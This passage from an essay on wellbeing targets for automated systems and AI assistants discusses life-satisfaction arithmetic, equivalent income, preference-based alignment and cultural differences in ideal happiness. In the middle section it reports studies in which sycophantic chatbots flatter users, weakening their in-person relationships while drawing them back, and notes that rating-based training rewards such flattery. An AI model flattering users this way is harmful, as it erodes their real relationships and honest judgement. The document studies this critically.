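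For an automated system that helps allocate medical care, negative values are the most alarming problem, but not the only one. Any fixed neutral point makes a year at a life satisfaction of 8 worth more than a year at 5, so the system would prioritise satisfied patients over equally ill patients with depression. A designer can avoid this by valuing a year of life the same for everyone and using WELLBYs only to compare improvements in life satisfaction. This departs from strict maximisation, but the evidence on neutral points is too weak to support ranking people's lives.

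Like summed shortfalls, average life satisfaction can improve when people die if the system counts only the living. Layard and De Neve avoid this by counting WELLBYs per person born, so an early death reduces the total if the lost years would have been above neutral.

### Giving extra weight to misery

If life satisfaction scores are simply added, one person at 8 and another at 2 count the same as two people at 5. Many people would prefer the equal outcome, and Layard and De Neve favour an approach that ranks it higher. They replace each person's life satisfaction, *W*, with a function that rises more slowly as *W* increases. With the square root, for example, going from 2 to 3 adds 0.32, while going from 8 to 9 adds 0.17.

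In a thought experiment associated with John Harsanyi and John Rawls, people choose between societies without knowing who they will be. If most people are cautious, they will accept a slightly lower average life satisfaction in exchange for a smaller risk of a miserable life. How much lower the average should be is a moral question that wellbeing research can't answer alone.

A designer can also apply the extra weight only below a misery threshold *m*:

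value of a score = W − (w − 1) · max(0, m − W)

Each point of life satisfaction above a threshold *m* counts once, and each point below it counts *w* times. Suppose *m* is 4, the top of the range that UK official statistics treat as low, and a university can raise either ten students from 7 to 8 or four students from 2 to 3. With *w* = 1, helping the ten students scores higher, by 10 to 4. With *w* = 3, helping the four miserable students scores higher, by 12 to 10.

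The second half of the formula is the shortfall penalty used for floors. As *w* grows, points above the threshold matter relatively less, and the rule approaches strict priority. If the designer ignores those points entirely, *m* becomes a pure floor. Maximising life satisfaction and setting minimum levels are therefore two ends of a range, and much of the practical disagreement between them is about how large *w* should be. They still differ at any weight, because this floor applies to overall satisfaction rather than to separate needs such as health or education.

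A cruder version counts only how many people are below the threshold. That gives a system no credit for raising someone from 1 to 3, so it would concentrate on people just below the threshold, at 3.9. Layard and De Neve recommend starting with the plain sum, then testing whether extra weight for low scores changes the decision. They also suggest looking for new policies first in the areas of life that cause the most misery.

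### Whether people use the scale in the same way

This arithmetic assumes that a 7 means much the same thing whoever reports it. Cooper, Heffetz and colleagues point out that most research on self-reported wellbeing makes this assumption implicitly. It could easily be false, since one student may save 10 for a perfect life while another gives it to any life without serious problems.

In a large survey, such differences may largely cancel out if they are unrelated to the groups being compared, but not if one group tends to avoid high numbers. Cultures also differ in how much happiness people want. Averaging doesn't help a system that chooses between two individuals. Giving extra weight to misery can make the error more harmful, because a student who reports 3 out of modesty then gets priority over one who is miserable and reports 5.

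Comparing each person with their own earlier score solves part of the problem. If someone always answers a point too low, the error disappears when the system looks only at changes. But a one-point rise may reflect a bigger improvement for one person than for another. People may also change how they use the scale, so a real improvement in their lives can look like adaptation.

The OECD's guidelines on measuring subjective wellbeing, which it updated in 2025, recommend asking about life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale. If countries follow them, differences between national surveys are less likely to come from the wording. But people who give the same answer, such as 7, can still mean different things by it.

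### Whether relabelling can reverse a result

Even if everyone used the scale identically, comparing averages would still be a problem, because the answers put lives in order but don't establish that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 7 to 8. If the two people in group A both answer 6, and the two in group B answer 2 and 9, group A has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. Squaring every score and dividing by ten keeps the order and leaves 0 and 10 where they were, but it puts group B ahead, 4.25 against 3.6.

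Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, examine surveys with a few broad answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy", each of which covers a range of feelings. Researchers often assume that the happiness behind these answers follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang show that if two groups' curves differ at all in spread, there is always a way to relabel the levels of happiness, keeping them in the same order, that reverses which group has the higher average. They reversed standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research this way.

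In an example from Bond and Lang's 2016 draft, 28 per cent of people in group B are very happy and 19 per cent are not too happy. Both figures are 20 per cent in group A, so group B looks happier. But the bell curve fitted to group B is also wider, which implies that its unhappiest members are worse off than group A's. If relabelling the scale stretches its unhappy end enough, group A has the higher average happiness.

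Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research* with a test of when relabelling the answers can reverse a result. For two groups, the test amounts to cutting the scale at every possible point and comparing the shares above each cut. If one group has the larger share every time, no relabelling can put the other ahead. Group B has the larger share at both cuts, with 28 per cent above the upper one against group A's 20, and 81 per cent above the lower one against group A's 80. Bond and Lang's reversal therefore relies on differences that the bell curves imply between people who gave the same answer. Kaiser and Vendrik call reversals of this kind speculative.

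Many results fail the test, however, so it matters how unequal the steps are. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) asked 1,127 people in the UK and US to answer the usual life satisfaction question, then arrange the numbers on a line so that the gaps matched how they had used the scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur scored each arrangement from 0, for equal gaps, to 1, for a scale on which a single step covers the whole distance. The average was between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on the method. Other methods, including one that compared people's ratings of their own height with their actual height, mostly gave similar or lower figures.

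Kaiser and Lepinteur then rechecked 28,522 estimates from 73 published economics papers. Some relabelling could reverse the direction of about 60 per cent of them. When the gaps were no more unequal than people typically reported, the figure fell to about 25 per cent, and it was close to zero for the papers' main findings that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Squaring the scores, as in the example with groups A and B, comes to about 0.19 on their measure, so a moderate relabelling can reverse a small difference between groups with very different spreads.

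This is a good answer to the claim that life satisfaction data can't support any ranking, but it is less reassuring about the size of effects, which a WELLBY calculation needs. Using 1.2 million US survey responses, Kaiser and Lepinteur calculated how much extra income would make up for the loss of satisfaction that goes with unemployment. For someone on the median income, it was about $226,000 a year with equal gaps, and from $186,000 to $312,000 with plausible unequal gaps.

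The study also doesn't show that different people use the scale in the same way. The task fixed the positions of 0 and 10, so it couldn't detect whether one person's 10 means the same as another's 8. Bond and Lang's tests consistently rejected the assumption that different groups report happiness in the same way.

Designers can test each decision under several spacings of the scale and treat it as unsettled if the result changes. They can also choose a target that doesn't depend on spacing, such as a crude headcount of people who answer below 4. The median doesn't depend on spacing either, but if it is 7, it won't change when someone improves from 1 to 3.

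### What a single score can hide

Suppose a social app makes a man less lonely but takes up so much of his time that he loses his job. On HM Treasury's illustrative figures, he gains 0.7 points of life satisfaction from being less lonely and loses 0.46 from being unemployed. The net gain is 0.24 points, worth £3,120 a year before counting his lost wages. A system that tracks only this total would not be prompted to change what it does.

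*Optimising for Flourishing* describes an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), who assigned people to use chatbots for three weeks. The chatbots differed in how sycophantic they were, meaning how readily they agreed with and flattered the user. People with the more sycophantic chatbots ended up less satisfied with their in-person social contact and more likely to return to the chatbot. If the chatbot makes up for that loss, a user's overall life satisfaction might not change, and the damage would appear only in a separate measure of relationships.

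A defender of the single score can reply that the score is supposed to work this way. People often accept losses in one part of life for gains in another, and a stressful job can be worth having if it brings a sense of purpose. If a woman takes such a job and her life satisfaction goes from 6 to 7, a designer who says she is worse off is replacing her judgement with their own.

The reply is convincing when the person has taken the loss into account, but weaker when the harm is invisible or hasn't happened yet. The same woman may have rising blood pressure that she can't feel, or may be drifting away from friends she will need in ten years. The formula for *S* includes those future years only if someone forecasts them, which her answer today does not do.

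Measuring the parts of life separately would help, even if life satisfaction remains the main goal. The UK's Office for National Statistics already tracks ten areas, including health, relationships and personal finances, using both objective indicators and people's own ratings. A system could maximise life satisfaction and still alert someone when one of these areas gets much worse. It could tell the woman with the stressful job about her blood pressure and let her decide whether the job is still worth it. When the system itself is causing serious harm, as the social app did, a warning isn't enough, and the designer needs to set a minimum level for the affected area that the system can't breach to raise the overall score.

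## Letting each person set the target

A life satisfaction target relies on people's own judgement of their lives, but it gives everyone the goal of a higher score, which not everyone shares. A composer may expect always to be dissatisfied with her work, and believe that the dissatisfaction keeps it good. A designer who wants to serve her could let her choose the system's target.

### Deferring to people's own values

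In *Normative Foundations for Well-Being Policy* (2012), the philosophers Haybron and Tiberius defend this approach for public policy and call it "pragmatic subjectivism". They argue from widely accepted principles of respect for persons that a wellbeing policy must not assume any theory of wellbeing, subjective or objective, and should promote whatever the people it affects consider good for them, such as pleasure for a hedonist or excellence for an Aristotelian.

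Pragmatic subjectivism is a rule about what institutions may do, so it doesn't depend on what wellbeing really is. Suppose an objective list theory is correct, and having friends would be good for a hermit who thinks otherwise. A neighbour may tell him so, but a public agency that arranges visits for his own good is basing decisions about his life on a theory he rejects. Under pragmatic subjectivism, the agency may not do this even if the theory is true. Nor may it assume that the composer's good consists in a higher life satisfaction score.

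The argument is weaker against a company that openly sells one idea of the good life, such as the maker of a meditation app, because people can delete an app more easily than they can leave a country. It is much stronger against a university's support service or a general-purpose assistant.

The relevant standard is a person's values, which differ from both passing wants and considered preferences. A father watching videos at one in the morning wants to see the next one. If he thought about tomorrow, he would prefer to be asleep, because he values being patient with his children. An app that responds only to his passing want will play the next video.

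Some values have little to do with a person's own wellbeing. A nurse may care a great deal about working nights when her ward is short of staff, without thinking that it makes her own life better. Pragmatic subjectivism counts only the values that people see as bearing on their own wellbeing, so a system that promotes her wellbeing has no reason to find her more night shifts.

Haybron and Tiberius accept that there is no canonical way to determine what people value and that some indeterminacy will remain. The father might talk about patience in one interview and his career in another. To choose between these answers, a designer needs some idea of which is better evidence of what is good for the father, and that idea is already a partial theory of wellbeing. The rule therefore can't keep institutions completely neutral, but it can still rule out a great deal. For example, neither answer would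 justify keeping him awake.

### Correcting preferences

Economists have a more formal version of deference. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, call it the Deference Principle:

w(a, R) ≥ w(a*, R) if and only if a R a*

The wellbeing score *w* has to follow *R*, the person's own ranking of possible lives. Each life is described by attributes such as income, health and leisure, and "a R a*" means that the person finds life *a* at least as good as life *a**. Adler and Decancq defend this principle by appeal to autonomy. If Philippe thinks his present life is at least as good as the one a policy would give him, a planner who gives the new life a higher score replaces his judgement with her own.

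*R* may differ from what Philippe would choose himself, because Adler and Decancq first "launder" preferences, which means working out how people would rank lives if they were well informed and consistent. Laundering can also remove preferences that seem unethical, such as sadistic ones, though Adler and Decancq leave the details open.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that every such correction brings in ideas from outside the preferences themselves. Someone has to decide, for example, that a drinker's sober choices count and his drunken ones don't. A designer can limit this influence by correcting only factual mistakes and asking the person about everything else, but can't remove it entirely.

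### Equivalent income

If a system serves one user, it only needs to know how that user ranks the options. A system that divides a budget among many people also has to work out who is worse off, and it can't tell that from their separate rankings. *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach* (Fleurbaey, 2008) describes a way to compare people while still using each person's own standards. The method starts with each person's income and adjusts it by what they would pay to change other parts of their life.

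The result is an equivalent income. Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2013), in *Inequality, income, and well-being*, define it as the income *y** that satisfies:

(y, x) is exactly as good, by the person's own preferences, as (y*, x̃)

The person's actual income is *y*, and their actual health or other non-income circumstances are *x*. Economists call *x̃* the reference value. Unlike the reference value in a feedback loop, it is only a common point for comparing people, and no system has to move anyone towards it. The definition implies that *y** equals *y* minus what the person would pay to go from *x* to *x̃*.

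Suppose the reference value is full health. Ana earns €30,000 a year, has chronic pain and would give up €12,000 a year to be healthy, so her equivalent income is €18,000. Ben is healthy, so his equivalent income is the €20,000 he earns. Ana is worse off, although she earns 50% more.

Willingness to pay usually favours the rich. If Carla has the same pain as Ana but earns €10,000, she may be able to give up only €3,000, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would value Ana's relief four times as highly. Carla's equivalent income is €7,000, well below Ana's, so a fund that helps the worst-off would help her first. In *Equivalent income and fair evaluation of health care*, Fleurbaey, Luchini and colleagues similarly use the measure to decide how much weight each patient's gains should get.

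The method also avoids a problem with life satisfaction scores. It relies on what Ana would trade, so it doesn't matter if she never answers 10. Decancq and colleagues retell Amartya Sen's story of a rich man who is miserable because nobody likes his poems. A contented poor man may report higher satisfaction, even if both men would rather have the rich man's life. In that case, equivalent income ranks the rich man as better off because both men prefer his life.

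Letting each person set the target also allows for differences that a fixed index of living conditions would miss. BELSPO, the Belgian science policy office, describes a project that studied equivalent income for this reason. Some people accept a less demanding job to have more free time, while others prefer higher pay. An index with the same weights for everyone cannot accurately measure the wellbeing of both groups.

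### How the reference level can reverse a ranking

Decancq and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reference level can change who counts as worse off. Suppose Ben minds pain less than Ana does. He would accept mild pain for an extra €2,000 a year and chronic pain for an extra €4,000. Ana finds her present life exactly as good as one with mild pain and €25,000.

| Reference level of health | Ana's equivalent income | Ben's equivalent income | Worse off |
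|---|---|---|---|
| Full health | €18,000 | €20,000 | Ana |
| Mild pain | €25,000 | €22,000 | Ben |
| Chronic pain | €30,000 | €24,000 | Ben |

Each person's life and preferences stay the same from row to row. The reversal is possible only because Ana and Ben have different preferences. If Ben shared Ana's preferences, he would prefer his healthy life on €20,000 to a healthy life on €18,000, and therefore to chronic pain on €30,000. He would then be better off than Ana at every reference level.

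Some economists rejected the method because they thought the reference level was arbitrary. Decancq and colleagues reply that a reference level is suitable if, when everyone is at that level, it seems right to compare people by income alone. Full health is suitable because if Ana and Ben were both healthy, how much each of them would hate being ill wouldn't affect who was better off. Chronic pain is unsuitable because two people in pain with the same income don't seem equally well off if one finds the pain unbearable and the other barely notices it.

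This is a good argument for full health, but other parts of life have no such obvious level. Some people love their work and others would happily do half as much of it. Decancq and colleagues allow each person to have their own reference value, so someone who wants to work 25 hours a week and does so isn't counted as worse off. The same could apply to friendship, where one person wants two close friends and another ten. Decancq and colleagues admit that any cap is "rather ad hoc" for goods that people always want more of.

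Someone also has to decide which goods to list alongside income. Under equivalent income, applicants decide how much the listed goods matter to them, but they can't each choose the list. If the list includes owning a telescope, the strong desire of the student saving for one lowers his equivalent income and strengthens his claim on the hardship fund. If it includes only health and housing, his desire has no effect.

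### Respecting preferences and comparing what people have

It seems obvious that if one person has more money than another and is just as healthy, that person is better off. Economists call this kind of comparison dominance. Together with respect for preferences, it leads to a contradiction, which Ana and Ben's preferences can illustrate:

1. Ana is better off healthy on €19,000 than in chronic pain on €30,000, because she would prefer it.
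2. Ana in chronic pain on €30,000 is better off than Ben in chronic pain on €28,000, because she has more money and the same health.
3. Ben is better off in chronic pain on €28,000 than healthy on €20,000, because he would prefer it.
4. Ben healthy on €20,000 is better off than Ana healthy on €19,000, because he has more money and the same health.

Together these imply that Ana, healthy on €19,000, is better off than herself, which is impossible. Decancq and colleagues call the conflict a "deep clash" between two principles, and no formula will remove it.

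With full health as the reference level, equivalent income ranks Ana below Ben when both are in pain, even though she has more money and the same condition. If Ben would pay €4,000 to be rid of his pain, he scores €24,000, while Ana scores €18,000. Dominance would rank Ana higher, but Adler and Decancq note that it is still compatible with respect for preferences if it applies only to people at the reference level.

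Someone who thinks that pain is equally bad for everyone will find this unacceptable, because Ben gets less help just because he minds his pain less. A defender can answer that Ben himself wouldn't trade much for relief. That answer is weaker if he minds less only because he has given up hope of getting better. John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin held that people are responsible for their own goals and preferences, but philosophers such as Gerald Cohen have objected that upbringing, which nobody chooses, shapes preferences. The objection is a reason not to let Ben's preferences decide whether he gets basic medical care, though it doesn't show that they should count for nothing.

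### Finding out what people would trade

Economists often infer preferences from what people buy. Nobody can buy a life without chronic pain, so researchers can learn little from Ana's purchases about what she would give up for it. They can instead ask people directly, as Fleurbaey and colleagues did in a survey in Marseille. Economists disagree sharply about whether such answers mean anything, though Decancq and colleagues think health is one of the easier cases because most people remember being well.

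Life satisfaction data offer another route. Suppose a statistical analysis finds that chronic pain lowers satisfaction by 0.6 points and that each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of income raises it by 1.2. Ana's equivalent income is then:

ln y* = ln 30,000 − 0.6/1.2, so y* ≈ €18,200

A habit of giving low scores doesn't distort this result, as long as it leaves the ratio of 0.6 to 1.2 unchanged. But the ratio is an average across many people, so unless researchers estimate it separately for people like Ana, she gets a typical person's standard instead of her own.

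Ana may not know the answer herself. She might be sure that she would give up €8,000 to be healthy and that she wouldn't give up €15,000, but unsure about the amounts in between. Decancq and colleagues suggest using a range here, which for Ana runs from €15,000 to €22,000. Ben's €20,000 falls inside it, so the system can't tell which of them is worse off. It could still rank Carla below both if her range stayed under €15,000.

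### An opt-in wellbeing mode

A chatbot can ask its users what they value and ask again a month later. Whether it acts on the answers depends partly on its training. Developers usually show raters two responses, ask which they prefer, and train the model to produce more responses like the preferred one. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this works when people can judge success immediately, as with computer code. For relationships and hard decisions, this training rewards answers that please people in the moment, including flattery.

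Under one proposal, companies would offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that aims at long-term wellbeing. The user also picks a role for the model. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. When the model disagrees, it should briefly explain why, using the user's stated goals or the evidence. The user can overrule it, change the goal or switch modes.

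Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer each time, but after several weeks it has helped the user avoid facing the situation. Developers can't detect this by rating answers one at a time. The paper suggests three remedies, which differ in cost. Developers could reward features of individual replies that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. They could train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. They could also follow up with users who agree to it, and favour the kinds of conversation that people regret less.

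Users would set only part of the target under this proposal. They choose the role and state their goals, but the company chooses the outcomes it trains for, and not everyone aims for less regret. The composer might accept plenty of regret for a better symphony. Anderson and colleagues also list progress towards the user's own goals, which is closer to pragmatic subjectivism. The paper reports no trial of such a mode.

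Anderson and colleagues expect the objection that a wellbeing mode would be paternalistic. They reply that users choose it, get reasons for any pushback and can always turn it off. They concede that default settings and labels can still steer people, and want companies to audit those too.

The right to overrule the model creates a different problem. At one in the morning, the father can switch off the coach and watch another video, acting on a passing want instead of the value he asked the coach to protect. He could decide in advance that any change to his settings takes effect the next morning. But the system would then refuse an instruction from its user, which looks like the paternalism that the right to overrule is meant to prevent.

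### Guidance that users have authorised

Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that a user has authorised ("consented guidance") from goals set on the user's behalf ("technocratic imposition"). The father's delay is consented guidance, because he chose it for his own reasons and can remove it during the day. If a company imposed the same delay on every user because sleep is good for people, his phone might behave the same way, but he would have a legitimate complaint.

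On this view, people should be able to choose either a system that simply follows instructions or one that supports their long-term development. Laukkonen and colleagues say this does not mean satisfying every preference, however inappropriate. They are concerned with who decides what the system pursues, and they warn against products that hide the values built into them and present the resulting nudges as benevolent.

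Someone who turns on "wellbeing mode" hasn't obviously agreed to let a chatbot discourage them from messaging a former partner. A designer who takes consent seriously would therefore ask users about particular goals and methods. They would also ask again from time to time, because someone who wanted strict coaching before an exam may not want it afterwards.

### Whether preferences can represent values

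*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the assumption that an AI system serves people well by satisfying their preferences. Its first objection is that a preference records that someone ranks one option above another but not why, and a system needs the reason to predict what the person would want in a new situation. If the father prefers to sleep by midnight for his children's sake, he may happily stay up when they are at their grandparents', but if he wants to avoid migraines, he won't.

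People also can't always rank their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may have no preference between the two, yet not consider them equally good. If they were equally good, adding €100 to one option would settle the choice, but here it wouldn't. A single utility score can't represent this missing ranking. Equivalent income can't either, unless it uses ranges, because it requires people to put a price on everything in the comparison.

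Preferences also change. Laundering can handle changes that come from learning new facts, but a woman who takes up painting may come to value different things without having been mistaken before. Her earlier and later preferences may both be well informed, but the system can't follow both when they conflict. Following only her current ones would bring back the risk that the system shapes what she wants.

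Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preferences as a target for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. For a general-purpose assistant, they propose standards that fit its social role, based on an ideal of what a good assistant does. Everyone with a stake in the system would help negotiate those standards.

Later work has mostly extended this critique. *Full-Stack Alignment* recommends "thick models of value", which have more structure than a ranking or a free-text description of what someone cares about. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that values and preferences form a hierarchy, and criticises training methods that treat a deep moral commitment and a superficial taste as the same kind of feedback. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (August 2026), current methods still treat preferences as uniform and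 fixed.

A workshop paper from June, also called *Position* (2026), would restrict users further. It argues that even coherent preferences can lead societies into dysfunction, and that AI systems should aim to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Users and cultures could vary only what those limits leave open. These limits needn't conflict much with deferring to a person's values. If a dying patient doesn't want to hear a prognosis, an assistant can avoid ever raising the subject, and honesty requires only that it doesn't lie if the patient asks.

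The critique is a strong objection to targets built from clicks or ratings of single answers. It is much weaker against pragmatic subjectivism, under which institutions should already look past preferences to values. But pragmatic subjectivism gives little guidance when a person's values are unclear, conflicting or changing, and a standard for good assistants could help in those cases. It might require the assistant to ask before assuming, explain the options and avoid pushing the person towards whichever values are easiest to satisfy. The user would still choose the aims, and a wider group of people would set the standard for how the assistant pursues them.

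## Letting cultures and communities set the target

Letting each person set the target works only if the target can differ from person to person. The music in a student hall's common room has to stop at the same time for everyone. If sixty of the hundred residents want quiet from 10 p.m. and forty want it from 1 a.m., the software that controls the speakers can't meet both preferences, so someone has to choose for the whole hall.

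### The case for a shared target

Many parts of a good life depend on a community. Someone can care deeply about a minority language, a festival or trust among neighbours, but can't sustain any of them alone. A system that collects only users' reports of their own sleep, health and friendships will give these goods no weight.

People also form their aims within a community. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that identity develops through relationships, which makes it hard to separate one person's flourishing from that of their family or society. They note that Confucian traditions emphasise harmony and obligations to others, while Buddhist traditions seek freedom from craving. An app that opens by asking "What do you want for yourself?" favours one view of the good life.

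A third argument is that outsiders may impose a target the community doesn't share. Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, give an example from the OECD, which compares education across countries. When Japanese students reported lower life satisfaction than students elsewhere, the OECD told Japan's government to address the problem. The students' scores were above the midpoint of the scale, and the OECD hadn't considered that people in Japan might aim for less life satisfaction.

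The Japanese example is persuasive only if cultures differ in what they aim at. The argument from shared goods doesn't depend on such differences, because a hall needs one shared quiet hour even if all its residents grew up in the same town.

### How much people want

Researchers can test the premise by asking people how much of a good they would choose if they could have any amount. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, did this with 2,392 people in Australia, Chile, China, Hong Kong, India, Japan, Peru, Russia and the United States. Participants chose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. They also wrote down their ideal IQ and lifespan.

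Most ideals were around 70 to 80. More than a third of participants chose perfect health, but fewer than one in ten chose maximal happiness. The wording may explain some of this difference, because 100 on the happiness scale meant "only happiness, no sadness ever", so anyone who would want to grieve for a friend had a reason to choose less. But people also set limits when the question didn't impose any. Even with a hypothetical pill for eternal youth, only 29 per cent wanted to live forever.

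Hornsey and colleagues expected lower ideals in what they call holistic cultures, those influenced mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. They argue that people in these cultures tend to see good and bad experiences as connected, expect their circumstances to keep changing, and think of themselves as part of a social network. People who think this way have less reason to seek the greatest possible happiness for themselves.

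The results fit this prediction. The average ideal across the five goods with 0 to 100 scales was 74.4 in China, Hong Kong, India and Japan, and 80.0 in the other five places. A second study, in 27 countries, found a similar gap, 71.8 against 78.2. Its abstract gives a sample of 6,239, while its methods section gives 5,650 after excluding people who failed an attention check.

Hornsey and colleagues also asked about the ideal society, including its morality, equality and security. In the first study, the two groups of cultures gave almost the same answers, 71.2 and 72.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second study found no overall difference either, although people in holistic cultures wanted somewhat less freedom and creativity in society. The evidence for a cultural difference is therefore mostly about what people want for themselves, and individuals could set that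 part of the target on their own.

The table shows the average ideals for oneself in some of the countries from the second study.

| Country | Average ideal (0 to 100) | Classified as holistic |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 64 | Yes |
| Japan | 71 | Yes |
| Germany | 72 | No |
| Sweden | 74 | No |
| India | 76 | Yes |
| China | 79 | Yes |
| UK | 80 | No |
| Indonesia | 82 | No |
| Mexico | 84 | No |

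The average ideal is higher in China than in Germany, so a designer who gave Chinese users a lower target because China is "holistic" would have the order backwards. Individuals also differ more than these averages do. In the first study, the average ideal in holistic cultures was about 0.38 standard deviations below the average elsewhere. If the ideals in each group follow bell curves of the same width, a random person from a holistic culture would have a higher ideal than a random person from elsewhere about 39 per cent of the time. A country's average could be a reasonable default for a new user, but the app should drop it once the user gives their own answer.

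### Whether the gap comes from how people answer

People in some cultures tend to avoid the ends of the scale, as they do when rating their life satisfaction, which could lower their average ideal even if they want just as much as people elsewhere.

Hornsey and colleagues give three reasons to think that the gap between holistic and other cultures is real. First, it also appeared when people wrote in their own number. In both studies, the median person in holistic cultures wanted to live to 100 if offered eternal youth, and the median person elsewhere wanted to live to 150. Second, Indonesia and the Philippines, which are Asian and collectivist but not holistic by this definition, had some of the highest ideals. Third, a habit of avoiding high numbers should also have lowered the ratings of the ideal society, which used the same kind of scale.

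Together these are good evidence that response style isn't the whole explanation, although the written answers about IQ are weaker. The gap in ideal IQ was about eight points in the first study but only three in the second, and the smaller gap was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance after adjusting for differences between countries.

The cause of the gap is less certain. Hornsey and colleagues classified countries by their religious and philosophical traditions and didn't measure how participants think, so something else these countries share might explain the gap. They also recruited through online panels, and 41 per cent of participants in the first study had a degree, so the results may not hold for people with little schooling or no internet access.

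### Why the wording matters

Krys and colleagues reanalysed two datasets that together cover more than 60 countries and nearly 20,000 people. Participants rated how far "the ideal or perfect person" would agree with statements about being satisfied with life.

In the larger dataset, which covers 49 countries, 97 per cent of participants thought that this ideal person would be at least a little happy, but only about 15 per cent chose the maximum. About a quarter of participants were below the top of the scale and still didn't want to be happier. In the Association for Psychological Science's overview of this research, *Scientists Look Beyond the WEIRD World of Happiness*, Paul Bain, who worked on the Hornsey studies, says of such people, "Pretty happy may be as much as they want." A system that maximised life satisfaction would keep trying to change these people's lives to give them something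 they hadn't asked for.

Ideals were higher in countries that were more WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). The correlation was 0.56, and 0.51 after Krys and colleagues adjusted for how satisfied people already were. In Germany, 86 per cent of participants put the ideal at "very happy" or higher, while in Bhutan 81.5 per cent put it lower.

Krys and colleagues suggest that a mild climate and fewer diseases allowed people in north-western Europe to aim for more than survival. Their data fit this idea, but correlations between countries can't establish it, because north-western Europe differs from the rest of the world in many other ways. Response style is a smaller problem than it might seem, because north-western Europeans had the highest ideals even though they tend to avoid extreme answers.

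The two sets of results conflict over which countries have the highest ideals. Germany had the fifth-lowest average ideal of the 27 countries in Hornsey's second study but was near the top in Krys's data. Mexico and Brazil had the highest ideals in Hornsey's study, whereas Krys and colleagues found significantly lower ideals in Latin America than in north-western Europe.

Differences between the questions probably explain much of this conflict. Hornsey and colleagues averaged five goods and asked people what they would choose for themselves. Krys and colleagues asked only about the life satisfaction of a perfect person. A German could think a perfect person would be very satisfied with life and still not want a life without sadness. Krys and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have described the person they felt they ought to be rather than the person they wanted to be.

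Japan had low ideals in both studies, so the wording doesn't explain everything. But a designer can't use a number from either one as a country's setpoint. It would be better to ask the people the system will serve about the particular thing it will try to change.

### Whether happiness means the same thing

Cultures may also differ in what they count as happiness. *Happiness around the world* (Gardiner, Lee and colleagues, 2020) compared two questionnaires in 63 countries. One, from the United States, treats happiness as belonging to the individual and asks, for example, whether people consider themselves happier than most of their peers. The other, from Japan, treats happiness as something people share. It asks whether they are just as happy as those around them, and covers harmony with others and freedom from worry.

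Gardiner and colleagues measured how closely people's answers to the questions in each questionnaire were related, on a scale from 0 to 1. Unrelated answers suggest that the questions don't capture a single idea. The American questionnaire scored 0.94 in the UK but only 0.59 in Senegal, and it generally scored higher in countries culturally closer to the United States. The Japanese questionnaire varied much less, from 0.74 in Uganda to 0.90 in Peru, with no clear link to a country's similarity to the United States. Both scored lowest in Africa, so it may be that neither captures what people there mean by happiness.

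Some of the American questionnaire's trouble came from one question, which describes people who are generally not very happy and asks how well the description fits the participant. In Kenya, Vietnam and Pakistan, answers to it were almost unrelated to answers to the other three. Participants may have been confused by a question that runs in the opposite direction from the others, rather than having a different idea of happiness. The Japanese questionnaire also has nine questions, compared with four in the American one, and longer questionnaires tend to score higher on this measure.

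In every country, people who scored high on one questionnaire tended to score high on the other, although the link was much weaker in Indonesia and Uganda. The participants were mostly students, with an average age of 22, and Gardiner and colleagues didn't ask them how much happiness they wanted. The study is a good reason to test a questionnaire with each community before building a system around it, but it is much weaker evidence that communities have incompatible goals.

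### A lower ideal is not a lower floor

Suppose one community wants an average happiness of 70 out of 100 and another wants 85. Both would want to help a member at 30. They disagree only about someone between 70 and 85, whom the first community would leave alone and the second would try to make happier.

The surveys mostly found disagreement of this kind. Even in South Korea, which had the lowest ideals in Hornsey's second study, the average ideal was well above the midpoint. A Japanese participant who doesn't want a life of constant pleasure may still think hunger and loneliness are harmful. To find out whether the same conditions harm people everywhere, researchers have to study what happens to people in those conditions rather than ask about their ideals.

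Cultural differences are a good argument against making everyone as happy as possible and for letting communities choose targets above the minimum levels. They do little to justify letting a community lower those levels.

### Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index

Bhutan has turned a national idea of the good life into a detailed set of targets. Its 2008 constitution commits the state to promoting the conditions for Gross National Happiness, and the Centre for Bhutan and GNH Studies, a research institute in the capital, measures progress with a national survey. The index has nine domains and 33 indicators:

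| Domain | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Psychological wellbeing | Life satisfaction, positive emotions, negative emotions, spirituality |
| Health | Self-reported health, healthy days, disability, mental health |
| Education | Literacy, schooling, knowledge, values |
| Culture | Native language, cultural participation, artisan skills, traditional code of conduct |
| Time use | Work, sleep |
| Good governance | Political participation, public services, government performance, fundamental rights |
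| Community vitality | Giving time and money, safety, community relationships, family |
| Ecology | Pollution, wildlife damage, urban problems, responsibility for the environment |
| Living standards | Income, assets, housing |

Life satisfaction is the whole target in the WELLBY approach but only one indicator here. Each indicator has a sufficiency level, such as eight hours of sleep a night or six years of schooling, which a person either reaches or doesn't. A tenth hour of sleep therefore adds nothing. The levels are the same for everyone, so a touring musician who is happy with six hours a night doesn't reach the level for sleep.

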